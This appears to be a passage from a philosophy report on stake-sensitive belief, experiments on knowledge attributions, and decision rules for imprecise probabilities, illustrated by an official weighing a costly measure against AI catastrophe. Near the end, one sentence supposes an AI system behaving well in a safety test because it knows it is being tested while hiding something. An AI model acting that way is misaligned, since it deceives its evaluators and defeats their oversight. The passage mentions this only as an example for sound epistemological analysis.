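In *Credal Pragmatism*, Gao proposes instead that the stakes change a person's credence but not the threshold for belief. Gao finds it odd for Sarah to say, when her allergic nephew arrives, "I am exactly as confident as before that these are the almond butter sandwiches, but I no longer believe it." It sounds more natural for her to say she is no longer so confident. In *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, Gao (2022) gives a numerical example. You have tasted a salmon sandwich and found no trace of peanuts. Your credence that it contains none might be 0.8 if your guest merely dislikes peanuts, 0.7 if she has a serious allergy, and 0.9 if she has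 no allergy and you are in a hurry.

Gao thinks that serious consequences of error generally move credences towards 0.5, while urgency moves them towards 0 or 1. Serious consequences would therefore raise small probabilities. Suppose the official's evidence supports a 3 percent probability of catastrophe, which gives the measure an expected loss of 0.25 units. If the size of the possible loss pushes her credence up to 5 percent, she will expect to gain 0.25 units and will take the measure. But her calculation already includes the 50 units lost in a catastrophe, so she has counted the same loss twice. Anxious people may well think this way, but it is a poor way to choose a policy because it exaggerates the expected benefit of the measure.

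### Near enough to 20 percent

In *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019), Moss also explains why people say that knowledge changes with the stakes, without supposing that the official's opinions change. When you say that a meeting starts at three, you convey that it starts close enough to three for present purposes. According to Easwaran, Moss treats reports of belief and knowledge the same way. Strictly speaking, someone believes that Paris is the largest city in Europe only if they leave open no possibility that London is larger. When we say that they believe it, we convey that their opinion is close enough to certainty for present purposes, and when more is at stake, fewer opinions are close enough. Easwaran thinks this explains the cases better than existing theories of encroachment do.

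The idea extends to numbers. If the official knows that a catastrophe is between 15 and 25 percent likely, we might say that she knows it is 20 percent likely, because the difference does not affect whether she should take the measure. An insurer setting a premium would need to be more careful. Saying "exactly 20 percent" would require more precision, but she may know, strictly speaking, the weaker claim that it is "roughly 20 percent" likely. On this account, the precision she needs depends on how she will use the number, and a bigger catastrophe does not always require more precision.

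### The live-range test

The following test is original to this report and is derived from the official's arithmetic. Call an estimate *live* if she cannot rule it out, and suppose her live estimates run from 0.1 to 25 percent. The measure still costs 1 unit and halves the probability of catastrophe, so if the loss is *L*, the break-even probability is 2/*L*.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Break-even probability | Gain from the measure at 0.1 percent | Gain at 25 percent | What the live estimates favour |
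|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | −0.9985 | −0.625 | Doing nothing |
| 50 | 4% | −0.975 | 5.25 | They disagree |
| 4,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 499 | The measure |

When the loss is 3, she can justifiably do nothing, because even the highest live estimate is too low to justify the measure. When the loss is 4,000, even the lowest live estimate is high enough. She lacks the knowledge she needs only when the loss is between 8 and 2,000, because the break-even probability then falls within the range of live estimates. So raising the stakes can create this problem, and raising them further can remove it. She does not know in any of these cases that a catastrophe is 20 percent likely, but she does not need to know this when the loss is 4,000.

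A more expensive measure can also create the problem. It raises the break-even probability, so an official whose live estimates were all above it may find that only some still are.

The test assumes that the live range stays the same as the loss grows, but the range may change if Moss is right that high stakes make more reference classes relevant. Suppose that at a loss of 4,000 the official also has to take seriously an estimate of 0.01 percent. On that estimate, taking the measure has an expected net loss of 0.8 units, so her live estimates again support different choices. For higher stakes to cause this conflict, the lowest live estimate has to fall below the break-even probability, 2/*L*, which becomes ten times smaller when the loss becomes ten times larger.

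It may not fall so far. A larger loss gives the official reason to look for mistakes in either direction, and she may find reference classes that raise her estimate of the probability of catastrophe as well as ones that lower it. But if she cannot rule out that a catastrophe is impossible, then zero is a live estimate, and no loss is large enough to make all her live estimates favour the measure. Someone who thinks that high stakes always make it harder to know enough to act might be relying on this possibility.

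### Unstable opinions

If stakes affect what people believe or know, their opinions may change even when their evidence doesn't. Gao describes how this could expose someone to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Hannah has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and pays $4 for a ticket that pays $5 if the claim is true. Someone then offers her a $4,000 ticket on the same claim. The larger sum makes her nervous, and her credence drops to 0.6. She now thinks the claim is 40 percent likely to be false, so she pays $2 for a ticket that pays $5 if it is false. She has spent $6 on two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $5, so she loses $1 whether or not the claim is true.

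Gao accepts that a perfectly rational person would not be open to a Dutch book, but argues that people with limited time and attention do better if their credences respond moderately to the stakes, because this helps them put more effort into questions that matter more. This is plausible for someone buying sandwiches, but a government office has less need of the shortcut, since it can keep the estimate fixed and decide separately how much more research to pay for. Brad Armendt, who explored stake-sensitive beliefs in *Stakes and Beliefs* (2010), noted another possible reply, that familiar accounts of degrees of belief assume from the outset that they do not vary with the stakes, though this does not change the fact that Hannah lost a dollar.

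Outright beliefs can cause similar trouble. In an example from Schroeder, Sam is riding a Ferris wheel, and her credence that her seatbelt would hold if she leaned out stays at 0.98. At the top, where a fall would kill her, she does not believe that it would hold, and she is willing to pay 2 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it would not. At the bottom, she does believe it, and if she acts on that belief, she will pay 99 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it would hold. Together the bets cost $1.01 and pay exactly one dollar, so she is certain to lose a cent if she buys both.

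People who think that belief is just confidence above a moving threshold can say that Sam should never pay the 99 cents, because her credence determines which bets she should take, and it is still 0.98. Schroeder agrees that this protects her from the Dutch book but still finds her position strange. At the bottom of the wheel, she believes that the belt would hold and knows that she will soon stop believing it, so she expects to lose what she now considers a true belief.

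The objection is weaker against Moss. If higher stakes make more reference classes relevant, the official may go from knowing that a catastrophe is between 5 and 40 percent likely to knowing only that it is between 1 and 40 percent likely. Her credence can stay at 0.2 throughout, so no change in it leads her into a losing pair of bets. But the choices her knowledge supports do change, and she may find it just as hard to explain to parliament why she knew more last week than she does today.

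Schroeder himself replies that encroachment does not have to make beliefs unstable. Even if Sam could not rationally form her belief at the top of the wheel, it may be irrational for her to drop it there once she has formed it at the bottom. He notes that people do seem to keep opinions in circumstances in which they would not have formed them. Keeping a belief this way is harmless for the official if she has properly concluded that a catastrophe is more than 4 percent likely and then learns that it would cost 500 units instead of 50, because the measure is now even easier to justify. It is dangerous if she concluded, at 98 percent confidence, that there would be no catastrophe. If she keeps that belief and acts on it, she will skip a measure that is now worth 4 units to her on average.

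## What experiments show about stakes and knowledge

Many philosophers defend pragmatic encroachment with pairs of cases like Sarah's two lunches, where it seems natural to say that she knows what is in the sandwich at the first lunch but not at the second. *Knowledge, certainty and practical factors* (Vollet 2017) lists this appeal to how people use the word "know" among four main reasons for thinking that practical matters affect knowledge. The appeal fails if most people would say that Sarah knows at both lunches. That would not affect Fantl and McGrath's argument, which rests on their principle about action.

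*Contextualists* rely on the same kind of observation. They think the amount of evidence needed for "Sarah knows" to be true depends on the conversation in which someone says it, specifically on how much is at stake for the speaker, who may not be Sarah. On the traditional view, neither Sarah's stakes nor the speaker's make a difference if her belief and evidence stay the same.

### Does Bob know that the bank will be open?

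The simplest way to test this is to give people versions of a story that differ only in the stakes. Rose, Machery and colleagues did this with 4,504 people in fifteen countries in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019). Bob and his wife want to deposit some money on a Friday, but the queue at the bank is long, so Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife points out that many banks are closed on Saturdays. He replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, it does not matter much when they deposit the money. In the other, the bank will refuse a large and important cheque they have written unless they deposit the money before Monday.

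Each participant read one version and said whether Bob's statement was true. Among the 3,530 who understood how important the deposit was, 85 percent said the statement was true when little was at stake, and 82 percent did when a lot was. Cramer's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.051, below the 0.1 that researchers usually require to call an effect even small. The difference was statistically significant at three of the nineteen sites (in Spain, the UK and Japan). If stakes made no difference anywhere, we would still expect about one such result by chance.

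Participants may have been reporting only how things looked to Bob, who is sure that he knows. To test this, Rose and colleagues also asked them to choose between "Bob knows" and "Bob thinks he knows, but he doesn't actually know". With this question, 63 percent said that he knows in the low-stakes version and 58 percent in the high-stakes version. Changing the question lowered the figures by more than 20 points, compared with at most 5 points for changing the stakes.

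Readers' tendency to agree with a character can also make it look as if stakes affect their judgments about knowledge. In the contextualist Keith DeRose's version of the bank case, the character says "I know" when little is at stake and "I don't know" when a lot is. Many readers agree with him both times, but John Turri found that people agree with both kinds of statement even when the stakes stay the same. Some philosophers may have found DeRose's pair of cases convincing for the same reason.

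A few experiments with matched cases have found an effect of stakes. Chandra Sripada and Jason Stanley described a woman with a pine nut allergy whose dish might contain pine nuts. People were less willing to say she knew the dish had none when her allergy was serious, but the difference was less than one point on a seven-point scale, and the average answers were close to neutral in both versions. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, reports that another team repeated the experiment and found no effect in the pairs of stories where Sripada and Stanley had found one, but did find an effect in the pair where they had not.

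This is good evidence that raising the stakes in the usual stories hardly changes what most people say. It is weaker evidence against encroachment, because the stakes may not have been high enough. Suppose Bob gains 1 unit by skipping the queue and loses 100 if he finds the bank closed. He can then rationally rely on the bank being open if the probability that it is closed is below about 1 percent. A participant who thinks the probability is half a percent could accept Fantl and McGrath's principle and still say that Bob knows. The story also tells readers that the bank will be open, which may make Bob's evidence look better than it is. Rose and colleagues did not ask participants how likely they thought the bank was to be closed.

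They also accept that their findings have little bearing on a theory of knowledge that does not try to explain how people ordinarily talk. Someone who thinks that Bob cannot know because he ought to join the queue can say that 82 percent of the participants were wrong, but can then no longer use ordinary judgments as evidence for that view.

### How many times must Peter proofread?

Ángel Pinillos instead asked how much evidence a person needs in order to know something. In his experiment, a student called Peter has written a two-page paper and wants it to have no typos. In the low-stakes version, the paper is a rough draft and a few typos won't matter, while in the high-stakes version, he will lose his scholarship if there is a single typo. Pinillos asked participants how many times Peter "has to proofread his paper before he knows" that it is free of typos. The median answer was two in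 the low-stakes version and five in the high-stakes version.

This is a much bigger difference than Rose and colleagues found, and it also seems reliable. According to Francis and Beaman's *The role of confidence in knowledge ascriptions* (2023), experiments that ask how much evidence someone needs have consistently found an effect of stakes, while those that ask whether a character knows have not.

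Buckwalter and Schaffer argue in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes* (2015) that the effect has nothing to do with knowledge. They replaced "knows" in Pinillos's question with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", and people still gave higher numbers when more was at stake. Hoping that a paper has no typos doesn't require reading it five times, so Buckwalter and Schaffer conclude that participants were responding to "has to" and saying how often Peter ought to proofread.

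Expected utility can produce the same answers without any standard for knowledge. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the paper contains a typo, each reading halves that chance, and each reading takes Peter 1 unit of effort. If a typo would be as bad for him as 15 units of effort, his second reading is worth 1.5 units and his third only 0.75, so he should stop after two. If a typo would be as bad as 100 units, his fifth reading is worth 1.25 units and his sixth 0.625, so he should stop after five. These numbers are invented to match the medians. A participant who thought only about how careful Peter should be could therefore have answered as Pinillos's participants did.

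Pinillos and Joseph Simpson replied with another experiment, described in a review of *Advances in Experimental Epistemology*. They asked the same people about both knowing and hoping, one after the other. The average answers were now between three and four readings for knowing and between one and two for hoping. So people do pay attention to the verb when they can compare the two questions, and they think knowing takes more evidence than hoping.

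That answers the suggestion that participants ignored the word "knows", but it doesn't answer the whole objection. People could think that knowing takes about two more readings than hoping whatever the stakes, and also that Peter should do extra proofreading when his scholarship is at risk. The results would show that stakes affect knowledge in particular only if raising the stakes changed the answers about knowing more than the answers about hoping.

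Even then, people may not apply the standards they describe. Shurakov cites a finding by Porter and colleagues that people's beliefs about the evidence needed for knowledge do not match how they ascribe it. Someone might say that Peter has to read his paper five times before he knows, then meet a student who has read hers three times and say that she knows.

### Taking back "I know"

In *Much at stake in knowledge*, Dinges and Zakkou (2021) asked people whether they would take back a claim to know something. Participants imagined that they had driven past the bank and told a colleague, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow", because they remembered being there on a Saturday three weeks before. Their partner then rang, and some participants heard only about a sick child and a request to water the plants. Others learned that it would be a disaster if they did not deposit their pay by Saturday.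 A third group received evidence that the bank might no longer open on Saturdays. The colleague then asked whether they stood by their claim.

Shurakov repeated the experiment with 100 people in each group. He also tried a version in which the participant had said that the colleague, Peter, knew the bank would be open. Another version included only people who had chosen "I know" over "I don't know" at the start. The table shows how many no longer stood by the claim.

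| | Unrelated news | Higher stakes | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Shurakov, same experiment | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Shurakov, claim about Peter | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Shurakov, only people who chose "I know" | 6% | 43% | 95% |

In Shurakov's three versions, the difference between unrelated news and higher stakes had a Cramer's V of 0.42 to 0.51, eight to ten times what Rose and colleagues found. Dinges and Zakkou also found an effect with a story about typos, in which 24 percent withdrew the claim after the stakes rose, compared with 5.9 percent after unrelated news.

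The most natural objection is that high stakes simply remind people of ways they could be wrong. Dinges and Zakkou tested this and found that thinking of more possible errors explains only part of the effect. Another worry is that participants could see what had changed. Bob's readers saw only one version of his story, whereas these participants made a claim, heard alarming news and then had to say whether they stood by the claim. The call about the plants shows that being asked again is not enough to make people back down. But that call gave participants no reason to think its news was meant to affect their answer, as the alarming news may have done.

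It is also unclear what people mean when they stop standing by a claim. They might think that they never knew, that they knew until the call, or that they still know but should join the queue to be safe. Jackson would say something like the last of these about the surgeon, who knows which kidney is diseased but should still check the notes. Asking someone to stand by a claim when a disaster depends on it is asking for a kind of guarantee, which people might refuse to give even for something they know. Shurakov acknowledges that not standing by a claim may differ from retracting it. Asking those who backed down whether they had known before the call, and whether they knew now, would help to separate these possibilities.

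The result for the version about Peter is hard to explain on the encroachment view. The bill belongs to the participant, so nothing more is at stake for Peter after the call, and on that view he should know just as much as before. Yet 61 percent no longer stood by the claim that he knew. Contextualists can explain this easily, since the stakes have risen for the speaker. A defender of encroachment can appeal to John Hawthorne's suggestion that people project their own lack of knowledge onto others. Saying that Peter knows the bank will be open also commits you to the claim that it will be open, so if you are no longer sure of that, you will not want to say that he knows it.

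DeRose objects that projection cannot explain a case in which the speaker has much better evidence than Peter, for example because her partner works at the bank. She would still know that the bank will be open, so she would have no ignorance to project, but she might no longer say that Peter knows. Shurakov points out that it would take another experiment to find out whether people respond this way.

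### Nagel's explanation

Jennifer Nagel's explanation of the stakes effect fits the traditional view. When a mistake would have serious consequences, people usually become less confident and want more evidence before they make up their minds. We expect this of one another, so when we hear that someone's house or scholarship is at risk, we assume that she is less sure than she would otherwise be. If the story makes it clear that she is just as sure, she seems to have made up her mind too quickly. Either way she seems to know less, because knowledge requires a settled and well-formed belief. We need not suppose that the stakes themselves are part of what makes a belief knowledge.

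This fits the retraction experiments well. If you imagine being told that you face a disaster, you may well become less sure that the bank will be open. On Gao's view this drop in confidence can be reasonable, but Nagel's explanation works either way. Shurakov did ask participants how confident they were in their answers, but someone can be very confident that she should not stand by her claim that the bank will be open. To test Nagel's explanation, he would have had to ask participants, both before and after the call, how likely the bank was to be open.

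The results for Bob are harder for Nagel to explain. Bob is equally sure of himself in both versions, so he should seem hasty when a lot is at stake, and participants should be noticeably less willing to say that he knows, but they were only slightly less willing. Nagel can reply that few participants thought that carefully about Bob's state of mind, but a defender of encroachment can also say that few thought that carefully about what was at stake for him.

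### An experiment about probabilities

The bank and typo cases are about plain facts, so participants' answers do not show whether people would say that an official who knows a catastrophe is 20 percent likely would no longer know this if the catastrophe were worse. The following experiment, original to this report, would test this. It uses a flood instead of AI because many participants would already have opinions about AI.

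In one story, an engineer says, "I know that a flood is 20 percent likely this year." Her town's records support that figure, but records from a neighbouring valley would suggest 1 percent. A barrier would halve the probability of a flood. In a second story, she says that she knows a flood is 0.1 percent likely, and the valley's records suggest 20 percent. Each participant reads one story, with one set of costs, and says whether the engineer knows how likely a flood is. The table shows how confident she would have to be in her own figure to rely on it rationally, calculated in the same way as for the official.

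| Damage from a flood | Cost of the barrier | To rely on "20 percent" | To rely on "0.1 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | £100,000 | 16% | 80% |
| £50 million | £100,000 | None needed | 98.5% |
| £5 million | £400,000 | 79% | 20% |

If people deny knowledge when relying on a claim would be irrational, greater damage should make them less willing to say that the engineer knows the 0.1 percent figure, but not the 20 percent figure. A more expensive barrier should have the opposite effect. If they instead think, like Moss, that high stakes make more reference classes relevant, greater damage could make them doubt both figures, because the engineer would have to rule out the one from the valley.

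Nagel's explanation also suggests that people would doubt both figures, because they would expect the engineer to be more careful when a flood would be worse. To tell Nagel's explanation apart from Moss's, the experimenters could ask how sure the engineer seems and whether she needed to consider the valley's records. They should also ask whether she knows that a flood is *roughly* 20 percent likely, because some participants may reject only the precise number.

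The experiment would need about 2,400 participants for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 85 and 82 percent. The experimenters could use far fewer if they asked participants to imagine being the engineer and say whether they stood by the figure, but they would again have to find out what participants meant by refusing.

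## What to choose when no precise probability is known

An official who knows only roughly how likely a catastrophe is still has to decide whether to pay for the measure. Suppose she knows only that the probability is between 0.1 and 25 percent, a range that reflects how widely published estimates differ. As before, taking the measure is worth −1 − 25*p* units and doing nothing is worth −50*p*, so taking it leaves her 0.975 units worse off at the bottom of the range and 5.25 units better off at the top. Moss's norm permits whatever the correct decision theory for imprecise credences permits, but there are several candidates for that theory.

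### Five rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a set of probabilities to a committee whose members each have a precise credence. One member of the official's committee thinks a catastrophe is 0.1 percent likely, another thinks it is 25 percent likely, and the rest fall in between. Members who put the chance below 4 percent would do nothing, and those who put it above 4 percent would take the measure. The liberal rule requires only one member's support, so it permits both options, while the conservative rule requires unanimity and so permits neither.

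Jon Williamson argues that such deadlocks count against imprecise credences because they leave people unable to decide. The encyclopedia replies that imprecise credences are meant to represent people who have no grounds for ranking their options. That fairly describes the official's state of mind, but she still has to choose one option. A rule that forbids both can at most help her identify an option when it is clearly best.

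Other rules compare expected values directly. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defines one that favours the option with the highest minimum expected value, and another that favours the option with the highest maximum expected value. A fifth rule favours the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best available option at a given probability.

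| Rule | Taking the measure | Doing nothing | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Best above 4 percent | Best below 4 percent | Either |
| Conservative | Not best below 4 percent | Not best above 4 percent | Neither |
| Worst expected value | −7.25 | −12.5 | Only the measure |
| Best expected value | −1.025 | −0.05 | Only doing nothing |
| Greatest regret | 0.975 | 5.25 | Only the measure |

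Such disagreement between rules is common. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows this by applying several rules to one numerical example. So two people could accept Moss's norm, agree about what the official knows, and still disagree about what she may do.

Some rules are even more permissive than the liberal one. Suppose the official could also take a half-measure that costs 0.6 units and removes a quarter of the risk. Doing nothing is better than this below 4.8 percent, and the full measure is better above 3.2 percent, so the half-measure is never the best of the three. The liberal rule therefore forbids it. *Maximality* permits it, because this rule forbids an option only if a single alternative is better at every probability in the range. *Interval dominance* permits an option if its highest expected value is at least as great as the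 lowest expected value of each alternative. This seems much too permissive, because if a catastrophe meant a loss of 4,000 units, the official could still do nothing, although every probability in her range would favour the full measure.

The stricter rules have problems too. With the official's two options, the worst-expected-value rule depends only on the top of her range and the best-expected-value rule only on the bottom. The worst-expected-value rule can also select an option that would not be best at any probability. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias. You can take £4, or you can bet on either heads or tails and get £10 if you win and nothing if you lose. The lowest possible expected value of each bet is zero, so the rule selects the £4. Yet whatever the bias is, one of the bets has an expected value of at least £5.

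The regret rule can change its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. Suppose the official could also speed up the development of AI, which would bring 5 units of benefit and double the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 0.1 percent, speeding up would be worth almost 5 units, so the greatest regret for the measure rises to 5.925. The greatest regret for doing nothing is still 5.25, and for speeding up it is 12.75. Under the rule, she should now do nothing instead of adopting the measure, even though the added option ranks last.

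### A measure that might backfire

So far we have assumed that the measure is certain to halve the risk. Real safety policies can do less than their designers hope, and some can make things worse, for example by driving risky research to places with less supervision. Suppose the official knows only that the measure will multiply the probability of catastrophe by a factor between 0.5 and 1.2.

The worst expected value of acting is then −1 − 50 × 1.2 × 0.25, or −16 units, against −12.5 for doing nothing. So the worst-expected-value rule, which favoured the measure before, now rejects it. The regret rule still favours it, because if the measure backfires as badly as it can, she is 3.5 units worse off for taking it, but if it works as well as it can, she is 5.25 units worse off for not taking it.

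The worst-expected-value rule rejects the measure even without a risk of backfire. If the measure might have no effect, its worst expected value is −13.5, which is below −12.5. In a choice like hers, the rule will therefore reject any precaution that costs something and might be useless. It would stop people from buying most kinds of protection, although they often think of it as the cautious rule. The regret rule would keep the measure unless the measure might raise the risk by more than 34 percent.

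### Doing nothing needs a reason too

None of these rules makes doing nothing the default. If the measure were already in the budget and the official had to decide whether to cancel it, the figures would be the same. Yet people who distrust estimates of AI risk may conclude that the government should do nothing until someone establishes the probability.

The knowledge norm does not support them. To rely on the claim that the risk is negligible, the official would have to know that it is below 4 percent, and she does not, since she cannot rule out 25 percent. The norm forbids her to rely on that claim for the same reason that it forbids her to rely on the claim that the risk is 20 percent.

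Leaving *p* out of her calculation because it is unknown gives the same result as setting it to zero, even though she knows that it is at least 0.1 percent. She might say that she is not relying on any claim about the risk and is considering only what she does know, which is that the measure costs 1 unit. If she always reasoned like this, she would refuse every precaution against a risk that nobody could put a number on, however little the precaution cost.

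Causing harm may still be morally different from failing to prevent it. If the measure backfired, the government would have helped to cause the catastrophe, and some people would consider that worse than having stood by. But this is a view about how bad the outcomes are, and the official can allow for it by assigning a loss greater than 50 units to a catastrophe that she helped to cause. It does not mean that she needs to know less to do nothing than to act.

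She knows that the measure is certain to cost 1 unit, which is a reason against it, and that the evidence does not rule out a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which is a reason for it. The norm allows her to cite both reasons but does not specify how much weight to give each, so she still needs a decision rule.

### Knowing almost nothing

The liberal rule permits a person more options when she knows less about a probability. The next table shows this for measures that halve the risk of a 50-unit loss but differ in price. The official may either pay or refuse at any price within the range shown.

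| What she knows about the probability | Prices at which either choice is permissible |
|---|---|
| It is 20 percent | Exactly 5 units |
| It is between 5 and 40 percent | 1.25 to 10 units |
| It is between 0.1 and 25 percent | 0.025 to 6.25 units |
| Nothing | 0 to 25 units |

If she knows nothing about the probability, she is permitted to refuse a measure that costs almost nothing, and also to spend 25 units, half the cost of a catastrophe, on one that only halves the risk. An official who has never read a report on AI is therefore permitted some choices that are forbidden to a well-informed colleague.

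The norm was supposed to guide the ignorant official's choice now. A defender of the norm can fairly say that she ought to have read the reports, if there are any worth reading, but that criticism concerns what she did before the decision, and it doesn't apply if the evidence does not exist. This lack of guidance is also why Pettigrew's worry that people facing high stakes hardly ever know a probability is serious. If he is right, Moss's norm combined with the liberal rule gives very little guidance on the decisions that matter most.

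New evidence may not help someone who starts with no knowledge at all. Suppose an AI system fails a safety test, and failure is eight times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. A committee member who thought a catastrophe was 10 percent likely should now think it is 47 percent likely. But members at 0 or 100 percent stay where they are, and the other members' estimates still cover everything in between, so the committee's range remains 0 to 100 percent however many tests the system fails. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

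The statistician Peter Walley accepts this as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance, and points out that people who start with a slightly narrower range can learn normally. Susanna Rinard argues that nobody ever starts from complete ignorance. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (2020), Moss proposes solving the problem with constraints on the set of probabilities as a whole. Moss also has a simpler reply if the range represents what a person knows. Evidence can let someone rule out a possibility that she previously could not, even if no Bayesian calculation would reduce its probability to zero. The official's range could then shrink, but this reply leaves open how much evidence it takes to rule out, say, a probability of 0.1 percent.

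### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people do not have imprecise credences, because no rule for acting on them is acceptable. He imagines two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses you $10 if it rains and wins you $15 if it does not. Bet B wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it does not. You know in advance that someone will offer you A and then immediately B, and your opinion about the rain does not change. Accepting both guarantees you $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both, whatever you think about the weather.

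Someone with a precise credence will never refuse both, because A is worth accepting if rain is less than 60 percent likely and B is worth accepting if it is more than 40 percent likely. But if your credence ranges from 10 to 80 percent, the liberal rule lets you refuse A because rain might be 80 percent likely, and then refuse B because it might be 10 percent likely.

The official could make a similar mistake. On Monday she pays 1 unit for the measure, which the liberal rule permits because a catastrophe might be 25 percent likely. On Tuesday the supplier offers her half a unit back if she cancels. The rule also permits her to accept, because a catastrophe might be only 0.1 percent likely, in which case the measure is worth just 0.025 units. If she accepts, she has lost half a unit and has no protection, even though she has learned nothing new since Monday. An official with a precise credence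 would not do both, since she would pay only if she thought a catastrophe was at least 4 percent likely and cancel only if she thought it was at most 2 percent likely.

Elga considers several ways to prevent such sequences. One is to act on the midpoint of the range. The official's midpoint is 12.55 percent, so she would take the measure and keep it. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of imprecise credences. If her evidence is too poor to support a credence of exactly 12.55 percent, it is strange to say that it supports betting as if she had that credence. The midpoint also depends on how she writes the range. She could write the same range as between one in 4 and one in 1,000. The midpoint of 4 and 1,000 is 502, and one in 502 is about 0.2 percent, so she should do nothing.

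Alternatively, choosing an option might narrow your range to the probabilities that support it. If you refuse bet A, your range shrinks to between 60 and 80 percent, and you will then accept B. But then putting on a rain poncho ought to make you confident that it will rain, even though you know that your clothes do not affect the weather.

Elga also considers the idea that a rational person who refuses A forms a plan to accept B, and sticks to it. His example is Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused A, the plan requires her to accept B, but if nobody offered her A, she may refuse B. The money she could gain or lose on B is the same either way, so Elga sees no reason why rationality should require her to accept B in one case and not the other. He makes the same objection to the suggestion that each refusal is rational on its own but refusing both is not.

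This is a good objection in Sally's case, but a government usually cares about more than the immediate payoff. Companies and other governments make arrangements that depend on its policies, and they lose out if those policies keep changing. So having bought the measure on Monday may give the official an ordinary reason to keep it on Tuesday.

### What the argument leaves open

Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has a precise credence in every claim, but he does not say that the evidence always determines which one. For all his argument shows, one official could rationally have a credence of 0.2 and another a credence of 0.02 on the same evidence. Accepting the argument would therefore make the official's choices consistent with each other, but it would not settle whether she should take the measure.

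His conclusion also has the drawback of assigning the same credence to the two officials whose evidence supports 20 percent, though one has a long record of similar cases and the other has a few weak clues. If we allow imprecise credences, we can give the first official a credence of exactly 0.2 and the second a wide range. A defender of precision can reply that the first official's credence would change less if she received new evidence. That is a real difference, but it does not explain why many people would rather bet when they know the odds.

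Chandler illustrates this preference with an example from Daniel Ellsberg. A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or black in unknown proportions. It seems reasonable to prefer a bet on red to a bet on yellow, but also to prefer a bet on "yellow or black" to a bet on "red or black". Someone who maximises expected utility with precise credences must think red more likely than yellow to have the first preference, and must think the opposite to have the second. The worst-expected-value rule permits both preferences, because there may be no yellow balls, but two thirds are certain to be yellow or black.

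This rule also handles Elga's bets, as Elga accepts in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), which credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with an independent argument for the point. Suppose your range is again 10 to 80 percent and you think ahead. If you accept A, you will also accept B, because both bets together guarantee you $5, while A alone has a worst expected value of −$5. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because B alone has a worst expected value of −$7.50. You are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so you accept A.

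Others defend more permissive rules. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person's choices must fit together over time. Isaac Levi, whose own rule can allow someone to refuse both bets, sees no obligation to use the same probability in both decisions. Levi may be right that each refusal is defensible on its own, but the official who buys and then cancels the measure has still wasted half a unit, and she would struggle to justify that loss to parliament by saying that each step was permissible.

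Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, thinks we can avoid the argument by treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. On one version of this idea, it is vague which precise credence a person has, much as it is vague exactly when someone becomes bald. Whichever precise credence you have, you should accept at least one of Elga's bets, so it is definitely true that you should accept at least one, even if it is vague which. Likewise, the official should definitely not buy the measure and then cancel it for half the price, but she still can't tell from this whether to buy it.

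Elga's argument is a problem for Moss's norm for decisions even if everyone's credences are precise. The range in that norm represents what a person knows, which may be much less definite than her credence. Suppose the official's credence is exactly 0.2, but she knows only that the probability is between 0.1 and 25 percent. Combined with the liberal rule, the norm lets her choose as if her credence were imprecise, so it lets her buy the measure and then cancel it. We could prevent this by requiring her to pick one probability from the range she knows and keep to it until she learns something new. But that is close to the orthodox view that she should act on her credence, except that what she knows limits which credence she may use.

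### Whether to wait for evidence

If the official knows so little, perhaps she should find out more before she decides. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people with precise credences never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends this result to some kinds of uncertain evidence, which is what governments usually have to work with.

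People with imprecise credences may have to treat free evidence differently. In a puzzle by Roger White, he takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you cannot tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Since you have no idea how likely the claim is, your credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. This widening, called *dilation*, also happens if the negation lands facing up.

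Now suppose you can bet on heads, winning £15 if you are right and losing £10 if you are wrong. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth £2.50, so you should take it. After you look, its worst expected value is −£10, so the worst-expected-value rule requires you to refuse. If you foresee this, the rule requires you to pay anything up to £2.50 to avoid looking. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, prefer rules that permit people to avoid free evidence to rules that require them to avoid it. This favours the liberal rule over the worst-expected-value rule, although it is still odd that a rational person is permitted to refuse to look.

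A safety test of an AI system could work like White's coin. Good behavior is reassuring if the system did not know it was being tested, and perhaps worrying if it knew and was hiding something. An official who has no idea which is more likely might end up with a wider range of probabilities than she had before the test.

At least in theory, a better test could settle the official's decision whatever its result. Suppose a test raises an alarm 90 percent of the time if a catastrophe would occur without the measure, and only 2 percent of the time otherwise. After an alarm, her probability range would run from 4.3 to about 94 percent, and she should take the measure. After an all-clear, the range would reach no higher than 3.3 percent, and she should do nothing.

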